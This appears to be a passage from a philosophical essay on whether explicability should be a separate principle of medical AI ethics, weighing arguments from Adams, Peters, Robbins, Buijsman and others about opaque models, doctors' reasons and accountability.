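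Critics accept that explicability matters but deny that it needs a principle of its own. Frank Ursin and colleagues derive it from the original four principles. They argue that doctors should understand their tools to help prevent harm, that patients need information to consent, and that justice requires that patients can appeal against a decision. João Cortese and colleagues argue that if explicability always depends on other principles, it is only a condition for fulfilling them.

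Adams replies that these critics expect every moral principle to be a standard of the most general kind. In an older version of the four-principle approach, principles stood between moral theories and practical decisions, and people with different theories could agree on them. Explicability could be a principle of this sort. Adams compares it to Joseph DeMarco's *mutuality principle*, which requires people to prevent the four principles from conflicting. DeMarco says nobody can derive this principle from the other four because it is about them.

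Adams makes a good case that explicability *can* be a principle, but whether it is one seems to make little practical difference. Suppose an unexplained model saves more lives than an explained one, treats every group of patients fairly, and is used only with patients' informed consent. If explicability only serves the other four principles, as Adams accepts, it gives a hospital no further reason to reject the model.

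Its defenders could ask how the hospital knows that the model is fair. Buijsman reports Maya Krishnan's argument that people can detect discrimination without an explanation, by comparing a model's results across groups. But this works only for groups that somebody has thought to compare.

### Are doctors black boxes too?

Adams also considers the objection that the principle sets a double standard, since doctors are black boxes too. If it is wrong to use decisions that nobody can explain, then doctors do wrong all the time. If the principle applies only to AI, its defenders have to say why machines should meet a standard that people don't.

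Some philosophers accept the stricter standard for machines. Adams replies that other people can find a doctor's reasons in the norms of her profession, an argument that comes from a 2022 paper by Uwe Peters. A norm the doctor once followed consciously can keep guiding her after she has stopped thinking about it.

Citing a medical norm works well for explaining routine decisions. If a doctor can't say why she ordered a brain scan for a man with a sudden, severe headache, any colleague can, because doctors learn to rule out bleeding. It works less well for the decisions people most want explained. Suppose she ordered the scan for the man but sent a woman with the same headache home. The same norm applied to both patients, so it can't explain the difference. If the doctor took the woman's pain less seriously, citing a norm would give a false explanation.

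Adams accepts that widespread habits of thought can explain injustices too. But to show that such a habit influenced this doctor, the hospital would have to compare how she treats men and women, and it could test a model the same way.

A better reason to treat doctors and models differently is that doctors are under some pressure to act consistently with the reasons they give. Lim and colleagues quote Peters's remark that people tend to assume that those who give reasons also regulate themselves by them, and that this is often warranted. If a doctor says she sent a patient home because his oxygen level was normal, her colleagues can ask her why if she treats the next such patient differently. A model's explanation creates no such commitment. The language models that Somov and colleagues tested often gave answers that didn't fit their own reasoning after it had been edited. Doctors are inconsistent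 too, so this is a difference of degree.

It also matters more for accountability than for belief. In the later paper on trust in science, Peters points out that human minds are opaque too, so nobody can guarantee that experts who classify data use only relevant features, yet it can be rational to trust their classifications. A doctor could therefore have equally good grounds for believing a colleague and a model, but be able to hold only the colleague to the reasons she gives.

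### Explaining the decision instead of the system

If explicability is meant to hold people to their reasons, it may be enough that somebody can explain the *decision*. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argued that decisions need explaining when they can harm people, whoever or whatever makes them. Robbins also saw a catch in demanding explicable AI. An explanation of an output is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and those people could write an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This argument goes too far, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing down all the good ones. A radiologist can see at once that a letter on the edge of an X-ray is no sign of Covid-19, but no radiologist could write a complete set of rules for reading X-rays.

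In the 2026 paper, published in *Minds and Machines*, Buijsman argues that explanations help people correct mistakes, since a patient may accept every fact in her record and still dispute the conclusion someone drew from it. Explanations also give people some control over decisions that affect their lives. Buijsman thinks current methods can't properly explain the most advanced systems, and recommends that hospitals avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision itself, which leave the doctor only to approve or reject it. Hospitals can use opaque AI in other roles, provided that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, concern for results gives no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain.

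Suppose a model flags a mole as suspicious and the doctor takes a biopsy, which shows cancer. She can fully explain her decision to operate by pointing to the cancer cells, even if nobody can explain the flag. Her explanation is true, and the patient can ask another pathologist to look at the same cells.

When the model does *not* flag a patient's mole, a doctor who examines the patient anyway can give her own reasons for sending the patient home. But if the hospital saves time by sending the patient home based on the output alone, without an examination or biopsy, the only explanation anyone can give is that the model found nothing.
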